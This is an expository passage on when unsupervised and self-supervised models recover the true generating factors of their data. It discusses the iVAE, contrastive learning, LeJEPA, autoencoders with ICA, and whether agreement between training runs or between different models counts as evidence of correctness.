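*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (2020), an extended version of the study, adds that the measures don't always agree on which representations are disentangled. A low score can therefore reflect different kinds of failure.

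### What the theorem leaves open

Locatello and colleagues conclude that recovery needs assumptions about both the model and the data, not that it is impossible in practice. The model has to favour particular solutions, and those solutions have to match the process that generated the data.

One option is to restrict the mixing function. The theorem applies only if the alternative process is admissible, and a restriction can exclude that process because its mixing function may be much stranger than the original. The theorem does not apply to linear ICA with non-Gaussian factors, for example, because the alternative process would not be a linear mixture. But some plausible restrictions are not enough. Gresele and colleagues examined a condition from causality research that requires the mixing function to be unrelated, in a certain sense, to the distribution of the factors. The condition holds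 automatically for uniform factors, which Darmois's construction produces, so the construction always satisfies it.

Extra observations can also help, since the theorem assumes separate images from a single distribution, with nothing else recorded. Suppose the right-edge program draws a second batch of squares in which every right-edge position is equally common, but still draws the left edge uniformly between 0 and $r$. The coordinates $r^2$ and $\ell/r$ remain independent in the new batch, while the other two programs' coordinates become dependent. The order of images in time can help in a similar way, as can a second view of the same scene, a case that *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) analyses.

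With supervision, someone supplies the values of some factors, for example by measuring the widths of a few hundred squares. These values specify a quantity that the representation should match, although they don't reveal which program drew the squares.

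## Which added assumptions make recovery of the true factors possible?

The true factors can be recovered when a researcher assumes enough about how the data arose that only one set of factors fits, up to some group of transformations. Most sets of assumptions that achieve this require an additional observation with each example, such as a label or a related image, while one restricts how the factors generate the data. All of these assumptions concern factors that nobody observes. When the assumptions fail in experiments, recovery sometimes still works and sometimes gets much worse.

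### From agreement to recovery

Each proof uses a theorem that all models of a certain kind agree if they fit the data perfectly. It also assumes that a process of the same kind generated the data. One of the perfectly fitting models is therefore correct and, as before, since they all agree, the rest are correct too.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) applies this argument to variational autoencoders. Training fits the distribution of the data, but the aim is to learn the joint distribution of the data and the factors. If only one joint distribution in the model were compatible with each data distribution, a perfect fit to the data would also give the right factors.

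They show that this never holds when the factors have a single fixed distribution because, as in the impossibility theorem, one can mix the factors without changing their distribution and let the decoder undo the mixing. Nelson and colleagues note that the paper defines identifiability as agreement, and that recovery of the true factors follows only if the true data-generating process has the same form as the model.

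### The identifiable VAE

Khemakhem and colleagues' identifiable VAE (iVAE) adds an auxiliary variable $s$, which the researcher observes along with each example. It could be a class label, the time of a measurement or the previous data point. The factors must be independent once $s$ is known, and their distributions must change with $s$. The mixing function, which turns factors into data, can be arbitrarily complicated, but it must be the same for every $s$ and must never give two different sets of factors the same output.

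Suppose $s$ is the recording session number and there are two Gaussian factors with mean zero. Their variances differ between sessions.

| Session | Variance of $u_1$ | Variance of $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |

In session 0 the factors form a round cloud, so nothing distinguishes them from a rotated pair. But we can also compare how common an observation $x$ is in different sessions. The mixing function squeezes or spreads the probability around $x$ by the same amount in every session, so its effect cancels:

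$$\log p_1(x) - \log p_0(x) = \tfrac{3}{8}u_1^2 - \log 2$$

This comparison gives $u_1^2$, and comparing session 2 with session 0 gives $u_2^2$. Only the signs remain unknown. A continuous encoder that maps different observations to different representations can't flip a factor's sign for some observations and not others, so it recovers each factor up to a single sign.

The softmax theorem has nearly the same proof, with labels replacing sessions and log-odds replacing differences in log-density. A second model could fit the three sessions with different variances, so the general theorem first shows only that a linear map and a shift relate the two models' squared factors. Further conditions then rule out mixtures of factors. With $n$ factors and $k$ changing features per factor, the theorem requires $nk + 1$ sufficiently varied values of $s$. The example has two factors with one changing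 feature each (the variance), so it needs three sessions. It would need five if the means changed too.

In most cases, each coordinate of the representation then depends on a single factor, though possibly nonlinearly. One exception is when the factors are Gaussian and only their means change between sessions. The factors in each session then form a round cloud of the same size in a different place, and rotating all the clouds together gives factors that explain the data equally well.

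Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on simulated data with five factors and 40 segments of 1,000 observations each. They measured recovery by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average correlation between factors and coordinates after the best one-to-one matching. The iVAE scored above 0.95, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement scored much lower.

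A second simulation showed how a similar guarantee can fail for time-contrastive learning, an older method that trains a network to identify which segment an observation came from. When one observed variable was enough to identify the segment, the network classified the segments accurately without separating the factors, because it no longer needed precise log-densities. The iVAE did not have this problem, since it has to model the data as well as the segments. The published iVAE paper also extended its theorem to discrete observations, but the researchers later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim.

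### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give related examples similar representations and unrelated examples different ones. The related examples are often two copies of the same image with different alterations, called augmentations, such as crops or colour changes.

The usual loss is InfoNCE. Let $\hat u$ and $\hat u'$ be the representations of a related pair, and let $\hat u_1, \dots, \hat u_M$ be those of $M$ randomly chosen examples. For a fixed positive number τ, the loss for the pair is

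$$-\log \frac{e^{\hat u\cdot \hat u'/\tau}}{e^{\hat u\cdot \hat u'/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{\hat u\cdot \hat u_i/\tau}}$$

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that minimising this loss can recover the factors. They assume that the true factors $u$ lie evenly spread over a sphere of radius 1. The factors $u'$ of a related example follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a round Gaussian cloud on the sphere:

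$$p(u' \mid u) = \frac{e^{\kappa\, u \cdot u'}}{C_0}$$

A larger κ keeps the pair closer together. The distribution is isotropic (the same in all directions), so no factor changes more than another.

As $M$ grows, the loss measures how well $e^{\hat u\cdot\hat u'/\tau}/C(u)$ matches this distribution, where $C(u)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A flexible enough encoder can match it exactly. Taking logarithms then gives

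$$\hat u\cdot\hat u'/\tau - \log C(u) = \kappa\, u\cdot u' - \log C_0$$

Suppose that the representations lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{\tau\kappa}$. In practice the network can learn this radius. Setting $u' = u$ makes the first term on each side equal to κ, so $C(u) = C_0$. The equation then reduces to $\hat u\cdot\hat u' = \tau\kappa\, u\cdot u'$ for every pair. The encoder therefore preserves all angles, so it must be a rotation or reflection combined with a change of scale.

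The isotropic pairs are also why the rotation remains unknown. Zimmermann and colleagues prove a stronger result for factors uniformly distributed over a box, if the distribution of changes singles out the axes. A Laplace distribution does this, for example, because large changes tend to occur mostly in one factor at a time. If the loss uses the matching distance measure, the encoder recovers each factor up to order, sign and scale. Changes in video often follow this pattern. On outlines of pedestrians from driving videos, models trained assuming Laplace changes had an MCC of 74% to 81%, compared with 58% to 68% for models trained assuming Gaussian changes.

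### When the pairs are unrealistic

In simulations with ten factors, the best linear map from the representation explained over 98% of the variance in the factors, even when their distribution or the pairs broke the assumptions. Recovery dropped sharply only when the factors were more concentrated overall than within pairs, which made related examples hard to tell from unrelated ones. Recovery of individual factors was less robust, and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) fell to between 44% and 60% when neither the assumed space nor the assumed changes singled out the right axes.

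Recovering the factors was harder with images. Zimmermann and colleagues rendered 250,000 pictures of a coloured object under a spotlight, varying ten known factors that included the object's position, rotation and colour. The possible values of these factors form a box. In the table, linear recovery is the share of the factors' variance explained by the best linear map from the representation.

| Source of the pairs | Space assumed by the model | Linear recovery | MCC |
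|---|---|---|---|
| Small Gaussian changes in the factors | Box | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Small Gaussian changes in the factors | Sphere | 65.7% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary image augmentations | Sphere | 45.5% | 46.3% |

The last row is closest to how people use contrastive learning. Compared with the row above, realistic augmentations reduce linear recovery by about 20 percentage points, on top of the 31 points already lost by using the wrong space. In their position paper on self-supervised learning, Reizinger and colleagues object that isotropic changes can't describe large crops, which are important for good performance. They add that a later theorem by Rusak and colleagues allows augmentations of different strengths.

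*The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) still assumes that the true factors lie on a sphere, on the grounds that practitioners usually rescale representations to length 1. But rescaling the representation doesn't put the world's factors on a sphere. For example, the possible values of a white square's position and size can fill a rectangle.

### Classification

A classifier can also recover the factors if its labels depend on them in the right way. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) begin with DIET, a method that gives every training example, such as a photo, its own label. The network sees altered copies of the photos and has to identify which photo each copy came from.

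The theory assumes that every photo belongs to one of several classes, and that each class has a centre $v_c$ on a sphere. The factors of a copy follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around the centre of its class, so the classes form round clusters of equal width. If the labels of two photos $i$ and $j$ are equally common, the true log-odds between them are $\kappa(v_i - v_j)\cdot u$, where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the centres of the two photos' classes. The classifier's log-odds are $\beta(w_i - w_j)\cdot\hat u$, where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are its output vectors and β is a learned scale. At the minimum of the cross-entropy, the two must be equal:

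$$\beta(w_i - w_j)\cdot\hat u = \kappa(v_i - v_j)\cdot u$$

This is the equation from the softmax theorem, with the true factors in place of the second run's representation. Given enough classes with well-spread centres, we can solve it and find that $\hat u$ is a linear map of $u$. If the output vectors must have length 1, the map is a rotation or reflection with a change of scale. The argument also works if all photos in a class share a label, as in ordinary classification.

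This is consistent with the white-squares example, in which a classifier trained on labels for size lost the square's position. There the log-odds didn't depend on position, so the centres couldn't be spread in that direction. The paper's conclusion that an "(almost) arbitrary classification task" is enough to recover the factors therefore depends heavily on the clusters. The labels must carry information about every factor, and the true log-odds must be linear in the factors.

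In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, the linear map explained 99.8% of the variance in the factors when the network trained on class labels. This fell to 82.1% with 20 factors, and to 65.5% with five factors and much tighter clusters (κ of 50 instead of 10). Reizinger and colleagues suggest that examples from the same cluster overlap too much when clusters are this tight. Another possible reason is that a network can separate tight clusters almost perfectly without learning the exact log-odds, the same problem that made time-contrastive learning fail.

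They also trained networks to classify objects in image datasets with known factors, then tried to recover other factors with a linear decoder. On Shapes3D, a dataset of simple rendered scenes, the correlation between decoded and true object size was 0.99, versus 0.21 when decoding from raw pixels. On photographs of a robot arm, the correlation for horizontal position was 0.83, versus 0.14 from pixels.

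The theorem doesn't explain these striking results. In such datasets every category appears at every size and position, so the category gives no information about either. The networks had 512 coordinates, far more than the number of factors, and may have kept the other factors because nothing in training removed them. The researchers also decoded human annotations of real photos from two trained classifiers, mostly with better-than-chance accuracy. They acknowledge that these annotations are probably not the factors that generated the photos.

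### LeJEPA

LeJEPA, the joint-embedding method mentioned earlier, also learns from related pairs, but without comparing them with unrelated examples. One term of its loss pulls the two representations in each pair together, and a second keeps the distribution of all representations close to a standard Gaussian. Without the second term, the encoder could give every input the same representation.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that LeJEPA recovers independent Gaussian factors up to a rotation or reflection if related examples satisfy

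$$u' = \rho u + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

Here η is fresh standard Gaussian noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between each factor's old and new values. This correlation must be the same for every factor.

The proof shows that any curve in the representation makes related examples less similar. Every function of a Gaussian factor is a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. (The parts are Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another.) Between the two examples, the linear part has correlation ρ, the quadratic part $\rho^2$ and the cubic part $\rho^3$. If $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$ are the shares of variance in each part, the coordinate as a whole has correlation

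$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \le \rho$$

A coordinate's correlation between related examples equals the factors' correlation, ρ, only if the coordinate is a linear function of the factors. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and a coordinate stores the cube of a factor, rescaled to variance 1. The linear part makes up 60% of its variance and the cubic part 40%, so its correlation is 0.83 instead of 0.9. The expected squared difference between related examples rises from 0.20 to 0.34. LeJEPA's objective therefore favors the factor over its cube, even though both contain the same information.

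This also rules out the distance-dependent rotation from the previous section, which leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged but makes related examples less similar.

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, which covers all worlds where the factors are independent, keep the same distribution over time, and change by a predictable part plus independent noise. If the best whitened representation is always linear in the factors, the factors must be Gaussian. With other distributions, the coordinate that changes least between related examples always increases with a factor, but nonlinearly. In linear ICA, by contrast, Gaussian factors are the ones that can't be separated. The two results are compatible because LeJEPA's guarantee allows the recovered factors to be rotated and ICA's does not.

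A rotation does no harm for some purposes, such as planning. A fourth theorem in the paper shows that planning in the representation gives the same actions and cost as planning with the true factors, as long as the cost doesn't change under rotation. The researchers checked their proofs in the proof language Lean, assuming some standard background results.

### How LeJEPA's guarantee degrades

Training never reaches the minimum exactly, so Klindt and colleagues also bound the error of an imperfect encoder. Let δ be the amount by which the similarity loss exceeds its minimum, and ε the distance between the covariance matrix of the representation and the identity matrix. With $D = \delta/(2\rho(1-\rho))$, there is a rotation or reflection $Q$ for which

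$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat u - Qu\|^2 \le D + (\varepsilon + D)^2$$

For two factors with ρ = 0.9, the minimum loss is 0.4. If a run ends with a loss of about 0.418 and ε is 0.05, then $D$ is 0.1 and the bound is about 0.12. This is far below the factors' total variance of 2, so the bound is informative, unlike the one for autoencoders with nonlinear decoders. However, it limits the average squared error, while the definition of structural identifiability uses the largest error.

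In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear map explained over 99.9% of the variance with up to 2,048 factors. With 4,096 factors the share fell to 66%, but training on larger batches of examples restored it.

A harder test used a simulated robot arm with two joints. The encoder saw only images of the arm, and the true factors were the two joint angles. When the researchers drew the angles from the Gaussian process with ρ = 0.99, linear maps explained 95% of the variance both from angles to representation and from representation to angles. They then used trajectories from a trained robot policy, pairing images a fixed number of frames apart.

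| Pairs | Variance of the representation explained by the angles | Variance of joint 1 explained by the representation | Variance of joint 2 explained by the representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, 1 frame apart | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| Policy, 8 frames apart | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Policy, 64 frames apart | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

A negative value means the linear map did worse than always guessing the average. Even at the best spacing, the angles explained only half the variance in the representation, although one could still read both angles from it fairly well.

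The researchers see this drop as consistent with their converse theorem, but it isn't a clean test because the trajectories broke several assumptions at once: the angles were not Gaussian, one joint moved faster than the other, and the joints had limits. With the same arm and training method, recovery was good or poor depending on how the arm moved during data collection, so the researchers recommend exploration that resembles a random walk.

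### A world that preserves distances

Theorem 3 of Nelson and colleagues concerns an ordinary autoencoder and assumes that the mixing function nearly preserves small distances. If two sets of factors differ slightly, the resulting observations must differ by almost the same amount. The theorem requires no pairs, labels or auxiliary variable.

The proof reuses the argument for agreement between two runs, but replaces one run's decoder with the true mixing function $m$. The representation must then be close to a rigid motion of the true factors, and whitening and ICA reduce that rigid motion to a signed permutation.

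The theorem needs much stronger assumptions when the mixing function, which produces the data, replaces a decoder. Two runs can agree even if they reconstruct their inputs badly, as long as they do so in the same way, but recovering the true factors requires the autoencoder to reconstruct every input perfectly. The factors must also be independent and non-Gaussian, which agreement between runs didn't require. The mixing function must have low distortion as well as the decoder. The error bound uses the larger of the two distortions and has the same constants as before, so it is at least as loose.

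These assumptions avoid the impossibility theorem because the theorem's alternative factors distort distances, so if the original mixing function preserves distances, the alternative one can't. In the example where both factors are uniform between 0 and 1, the distortion is already large near the image whose true factors are both 0.9. Changing to the alternative factors there stretches small steps in one direction to 2.3 times their length and shrinks steps at right angles to 0.44 times. The distortion grows without limit closer to the corner where both factors equal 1.

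### The moving square

Nelson and colleagues use a moving white square to show what a distance-preserving world might look like. Let $r$ be half the square's side length, and measure the distance between two images by the square root of their total squared difference in brightness. If the square moves a short distance $t$ to the right, it gains a white strip on one side and loses one on the other. Each strip has area $2rt$, so the distance between the images is $\sqrt{4rt}$.

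The distance isn't proportional to the step $t$. For $r = 0.25$, a step of 0.01 gives a distance of 0.1, and a step of 0.0001 gives a distance of 0.01. The ratio of distance to step rises from 10 to 100 and grows without bound as the step shrinks, so no finite bi-Lipschitz constant exists with hard edges.

Blurring the edges slightly solves the problem. For steps much smaller than the width of the blur, the distance between images is proportional to the step, with the same ratio wherever the square is. The mixing function then preserves small distances exactly, up to an overall scale. That scale grows without limit as the blur shrinks, so Nelson and colleagues divide by it. Their result for sharp images therefore applies to a rescaled distance, not the ordinary difference between pixels.

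If the size also varies, distances are preserved only approximately. Larger squares have longer edges, so moving them changes more pixels, and the length of a small step in image space is proportional to $\sqrt r$. If the largest square is four times as wide as the smallest, some steps are twice as long as others, and the distortion is 41% even after the best overall rescaling. Theorem 3 still applies, but with this much distortion its bound is at least 2.5 latent diameters, which is too loose to guarantee anything useful about the factors, even in this simple world.

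### Tests with known factors

The method might still work where the bound gives no guarantee. Nelson and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on four image datasets with known factors, varying only the strength of weight decay, and then applied ICA to the representations. Their main score was modularity, which is high when each coordinate carries information about only one factor. ICA raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.65. The β-VAE, a variational autoencoder designed for disentanglement, scored 0.59.

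The appendix has results for each dataset, with slightly different figures for the autoencoder. It also includes QLAE, an autoencoder whose coordinates can take only a limited set of values.

| Dataset | Autoencoder | Autoencoder + ICA | β-VAE | QLAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (simple rendered scenes) | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D (photos of a robot arm) | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
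| Falcor3D (rendered living room) | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D (rendered kitchen) | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

ICA brought large gains on the three rendered datasets but almost none on MPI3D, the only one made of real photographs. ICA can only undo linear mixing, so it may have helped little on MPI3D because the autoencoder's coordinates were nonlinear functions of the factors. QLAE, which has discrete coordinates, averaged 0.76 and did better than the autoencoder with ICA on every dataset. The paper's claim of state-of-the-art disentanglement therefore holds only if it excludes methods with discrete coordinates.

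The experiment tests the method more than the theorem. Nelson and colleagues relied on weight decay to limit the decoder's distortion, and they don't show that the datasets themselves preserve distances. They also skipped whitening, because the representations had twice as many coordinates as there were factors and the unused ones contained mostly noise. Like the studies they compare with, they used the known factors to choose the best settings, which someone working with unlabelled data couldn't do. With only three runs per setting, some results are also uncertain. The standard error on Isaac3D was 0.17, much more than the lead over the β-VAE. (The scores themselves have flaws, which a later section covers.)

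### A test on cell images

Nelson and colleagues also applied whitening and ICA to OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. Biologists use such images to see, for example, what happens when they disable a gene. But images from different experiments or microscopes also have technical differences, called batch effects. Nelson and colleagues hoped ICA would put biological and technical variation in different coordinates.

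For each of six genes, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish altered cells from untreated ones and tested it on plates (trays of cell samples) not used in training. The main text describes training on 80% of the plates and testing on the rest, but the appendix describes training on one plate at a time and testing on all the others. The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random altered example above a random untreated one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

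They also calculated a concentration score, which compares the most useful quarter of the coordinates with the remaining three quarters. A score of 0.386 means the AUROC is 38.6% higher with the top quarter than with the rest. As a control, they randomly rotated the whitened representation.

| Representation | AUROC, gene EIF3H | AUROC, gene PLK1 | AUROC, average of six genes | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
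| Original | 0.682 | 0.803 | 0.690 | 0.163 |
| Whitened | 0.724 | 0.811 | 0.717 | 0.332 |
| Whitened, then ICA | 0.749 | 0.815 | 0.733 | 0.386 |
| Whitened, then random rotation | 0.725 | 0.792 | 0.703 | 0.287 |

ICA gave the highest AUROC for all six genes, though the gain over whitening was small for PLK1. All four representations contain the same information, because each is an invertible linear map of the others. Their AUROCs differ because the classifier was a collection of decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time and so do better when a single coordinate follows the difference between the classes. A linear classifier with no penalty on its weights would have done equally well on all four.

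The comparison with random rotation therefore shows that ICA finds more useful axes for this task than arbitrary ones, but not that these axes are the true biological factors, which are unknown. The most useful axes needn't be the true ones. For example, if disabling a gene makes cells both larger and rounder, a coordinate that mixes size and roundness in the right proportion would help the classifier more than a separate coordinate for each. Whitening with PCA also raised the AUROC, although PCA axes can be mixtures of factors even in very simple cases.

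The concentration score is weaker evidence. A random rotation of the whitened data raised it from 0.163 to 0.287, more than half the gain with ICA, even though random axes can't have separated biology from batch effects. The score also measures only where the information about altered genes is. To test whether batch effects are elsewhere, one could predict the plate or the experiment from each group of coordinates.

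Theorem 3 doesn't support the biological interpretation either, because a masked autoencoder can't reconstruct every input perfectly. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix, where they give masked autoencoders as an example of a model whose runs could agree without recovering the true process. The improvement on new plates is useful in practice, but it doesn't show whether the method found the true factors.

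### Choosing between the assumptions

Some of these assumptions are incompatible. LeJEPA's guarantee requires Gaussian factors, while the ICA step in Theorem 3 requires non-Gaussian ones. Observations alone can't show whether the real factors are Gaussian, because a nonlinear mixing function can give the observations almost any distribution. Klindt and colleagues accept this limit but argue that many important quantities tend towards a Gaussian distribution because they are sums of small effects.

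| Route | Extra information | Main assumptions | Factors recovered up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable VAE | A label, time or other variable for each example | Factors are independent given this variable, and their distributions vary enough with it | Order and a separate curve for each factor, in most cases |
| Contrastive learning on a sphere | Related pairs | Factors are uniform on a sphere, and changes are isotropic | Rotation, reflection and scale |
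| Contrastive learning in a box | Related pairs | Factors are uniform in a box, and the distribution of changes singles out the axes | Order, signs and scale |
| Classification with cross-entropy | Class labels or one label per example | Classes are round clusters on a sphere with well-spread centres | Invertible linear map |
| LeJEPA | Related pairs | Factors are independent and Gaussian, and all change at the same rate | Rotation and reflection |
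| Autoencoder with ICA | None | Factors are independent and non-Gaussian, mixing function and decoder nearly preserve distances, and reconstruction is perfect | Order and signs, with some error |

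## Can agreement between runs or models serve as evidence of correctness?

Agreement is evidence of correctness only to the extent that wrong representations would have disagreed. Researchers use it because they can retrain a model but can rarely look up the factors behind photographs or text. In disentanglement research, they have ranked models by how well separate runs agreed. More recently, they have taken similarities between very different models, such as one trained on images and one on text, as a sign that the models are converging on an accurate representation of reality.

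### When agreement counts as evidence

A large enough disagreement between two optimal runs proves that at least one has missed the factors. Agreement is only probabilistic evidence of correctness. Suppose a training method has an even chance of recovering the factors up to signed permutation. If it recovers them, its runs will agree. If it doesn't, its runs may agree anyway, with some probability q. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the method has recovered the factors, given that its runs agree, is then 1/(1 + q).

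| Chance that the runs agree if the method is wrong | Chance that the method is right, given that the runs agree |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 100% | 50% |

PCA belongs in the last row, since its runs return the same axes whether or not those axes match the true factors. More runs of PCA wouldn't help, because they would return the same axes too. Extra runs add evidence only if different runs make at least partly independent mistakes.

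### Ranking models by agreement

In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) relied on the case in the first row of the table. They worked with variational autoencoders (VAEs), then the leading method for disentanglement, and assumed that runs which separate the factors learn much the same representation, while each failed run mixes the factors differently. If so, a model that agrees with those from other runs is probably disentangled, and one can find good models without knowing the factors.

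Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR) trains many models from different random seeds for each setting, then compares each model with others that have the same setting. For each pair, it tabulates how strongly each coordinate of one model is related to each coordinate of the other, ignoring signs and leaving out coordinates that the VAE has effectively switched off. In each row and column of the table, it squares the largest entry and divides by the sum of the entries. The pair's score is the average of these numbers, and a model's final score is the median over its pairs.

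Suppose each run has two coordinates, and we fill the table with ordinary correlations. If the runs match up to order and sign, every row and column contains a 1 and a 0, and the score is 1. If the coordinates are whitened and the second run is the first rotated by 45 degrees, all four correlations are 0.71. Each term is then 0.71² / (0.71 + 0.71), and the score is 0.35. Duan and colleagues used rank correlations or the weights from a sparse linear regression, which worked slightly better. Two runs of whitened PCA on the earlier mixtures of two sources would also score 1, although both would return the same wrong mixtures.

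Duan and colleagues applied the method to 5,400 models, covering six types of VAE, six settings, 50 seeds and three datasets. For the two datasets with known factors, they used models that Locatello and colleagues had already trained and scored. Ranking by agreement had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with four scores that use the true factors. Comparing each model with models from all settings raised this to 0.60. The four scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another, so agreement did nearly as well as a typical score that uses the true factors.

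This was impressive because Locatello and colleagues had found no reliable way to identify good runs without the factors. Even five comparisons per model worked fairly well. In one test, the correlation with a supervised score was 0.51 with five comparisons and 0.61 with 45.

Some of the correlation may come from the settings, though. In the β-VAE, a common type of model, more models had high agreement when the loss favored independent coordinates more strongly. If this also improves disentanglement, agreement could help identify good settings without being much help in identifying which individual run is right.

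Duan and colleagues also point out that the method can't find a single good model among bad ones, because no other model agrees with the good one. They add that it doesn't penalise a model for finding only some of the factors, and that such models often score higher than those that find them all.

*Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) identifies two assumptions behind UDR: that disentangled representations resemble one another, and that entangled ones don't. Duan and colleagues had limited evidence for the second. They cited experiments in which networks trained on the same task learned different hidden representations, and acknowledged that there was little theory. They based the first on an explanation of why VAEs disentangle at all, but that explanation casts doubt on the second.

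### Why VAEs keep finding the same axes

In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) investigated why trained VAEs often put each factor on its own axis. In the idealised theory, a VAE has the same rotation problem as ICA with Gaussian factors, so its loss shouldn't favour any particular axes.

They traced this to the noise that a VAE adds to its representation during training. The noise is independent across coordinates, and the encoder sets its spread for each one. Reducing the noise makes reconstruction easier but increases another term in the loss. When the noise is small, that term depends on the spreads only through their product.

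With two coordinates, let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be the spreads, and fix their product at $s$. Let $a$ be the squared distance that the decoder's output moves when the first coordinate changes by 1, and $b$ the same for the second coordinate. For a linear decoder, the noise adds an average reconstruction error of

$$a\sigma_1^2 + b\sigma_2^2 \;\ge\; 2s\sqrt{ab}$$

and the encoder can reach this minimum by putting less noise on the coordinate that matters more. Rotating the representation changes $a$ and $b$ but not their sum. The error is therefore smallest when $a$ and $b$ are as unequal as possible, which happens at the PCA axes.

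In the earlier example, the observations were $x_1 = 2u_1 + u_2$ and $x_2 = u_2$. Changing $u_1$ by 1 moves the observation by (2, 0), and changing $u_2$ by 1 moves it by (1, 1), so $a = 4$ and $b = 2$. For a representation that contains the true sources, the extra error is about $5.7s$. For the whitened PCA components, $a$ and $b$ are 5.24 and 0.76, and the extra error is $4s$. A linear VAE would therefore have a lower loss with the wrong axes than with the true sources, so its runs would agree on the wrong axes.

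If the observations were $x_1 = 2u_1$ and $x_2 = u_2$ instead, the PCA axes would match the true sources, and the same VAE, with the same bias, would recover them.

For nonlinear decoders, Rolínek and colleagues proved a local version, in which small changes in different coordinates move the output in perpendicular directions. They also tested the explanation by letting the noise in different coordinates be correlated, which restores the loss's invariance to rotation. On dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes, the disentanglement score of a β-VAE fell from 0.33 to 0.12, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary autoencoder. The independent noise was probably chosen for computational convenience, which is why the paper's title says "by accident".

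Duan and colleagues took this mechanism as a reason to trust agreement between runs. Factors typically change the pixels by different amounts (moving a shape changes more pixels than resizing it, for example), so VAEs should separate them the same way across runs. But by the same argument, runs could agree on the wrong axes if the directions of greatest variation are not the factors.

### Moving the preferred axes

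Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, deliberately created such a case. They trained a β-VAE several times on each of two datasets, dSprites and Shapes3D, and kept one run that separated the factors well and one that mixed them. They then trained a network to add a faint pattern to every image. The pattern made images easier to reconstruct from the mixed representation and harder from the separated one. On a scale from 0 to 1, it changed no pixel by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D, and it left the factors unchanged.

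They then trained new models on the altered images, with ten seeds each. As a control, they added random noise of the same strength to the original images. The table gives the results for Shapes3D, scored by the mutual information gap, which is high when one coordinate contains much more information about a factor than any other does.

| Method | Original images | Altered images | Images with random noise |
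|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| TC-β-VAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL (not a VAE) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

All four VAEs did much worse on the altered images, although random noise of the same strength did not lower their scores. The β-VAE's score fell almost to that of an ordinary autoencoder on the original images (0.06). Permutation contrastive learning (PCL), which learns from the order of images in time and isn't a VAE, was unaffected. The results on dSprites were less clear. The β-VAE dropped from 0.23 to 0.07, but random noise alone reduced its score to 0.14, and FactorVAE did slightly better on the altered images than on the noisy ones.

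SlowVAE's drop is the most surprising because the model also learns from changes over time and has been proven able to identify the factors. Zietlow and colleagues conclude that in practice it still depended on the local variation in the images.

Zietlow and colleagues measured how well each run matched the factors on the altered images, but not how well the runs matched one another, so their experiment doesn't show whether the runs still agreed. If Rolínek and colleagues' explanation is right, we would expect many runs to agree on the new, wrong axes. The low scores alone don't show this, because runs that fail in different ways would also score low.

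An appendix shows four badly entangled β-VAEs trained on the original images. All four mixed wall colour and scene orientation "in a very similar way". In the plane formed by two coordinates, colour was the angle around the centre and orientation was the distance from it. This is only a visual comparison of four runs, but it contradicts the assumption that each failed run mixes the factors differently. UDR might still give such runs low scores, because it compares single coordinates, and rotating the plane changes both coordinates without changing the pattern.

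UDR's success on the standard datasets is therefore weak evidence that it will work on other data. Comparing a β-VAE with PCL would have been a better check than comparing it with another β-VAE, because the altered images affected only one of the two methods.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Agreement between very different models should be harder to explain by a shared bias. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as neural networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text.

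The definition of statistical identifiability doesn't cover this hypothesis, because the models differ in their losses, their data and even their kinds of input. But if an image model and a language model had both recovered the same factors, their representations would agree, so a mismatch would show that they hadn't. A match would leave open whether they had, as it does for two VAEs.

Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures according to the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its own caption according to the language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. Stronger language models overlapped more with vision models, but the overlap was still low. For one typical pair of models it was 0.135,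 or about 1.4 shared neighbours out of ten, where chance would give 0.1 shared neighbours.

### How similar are the models?

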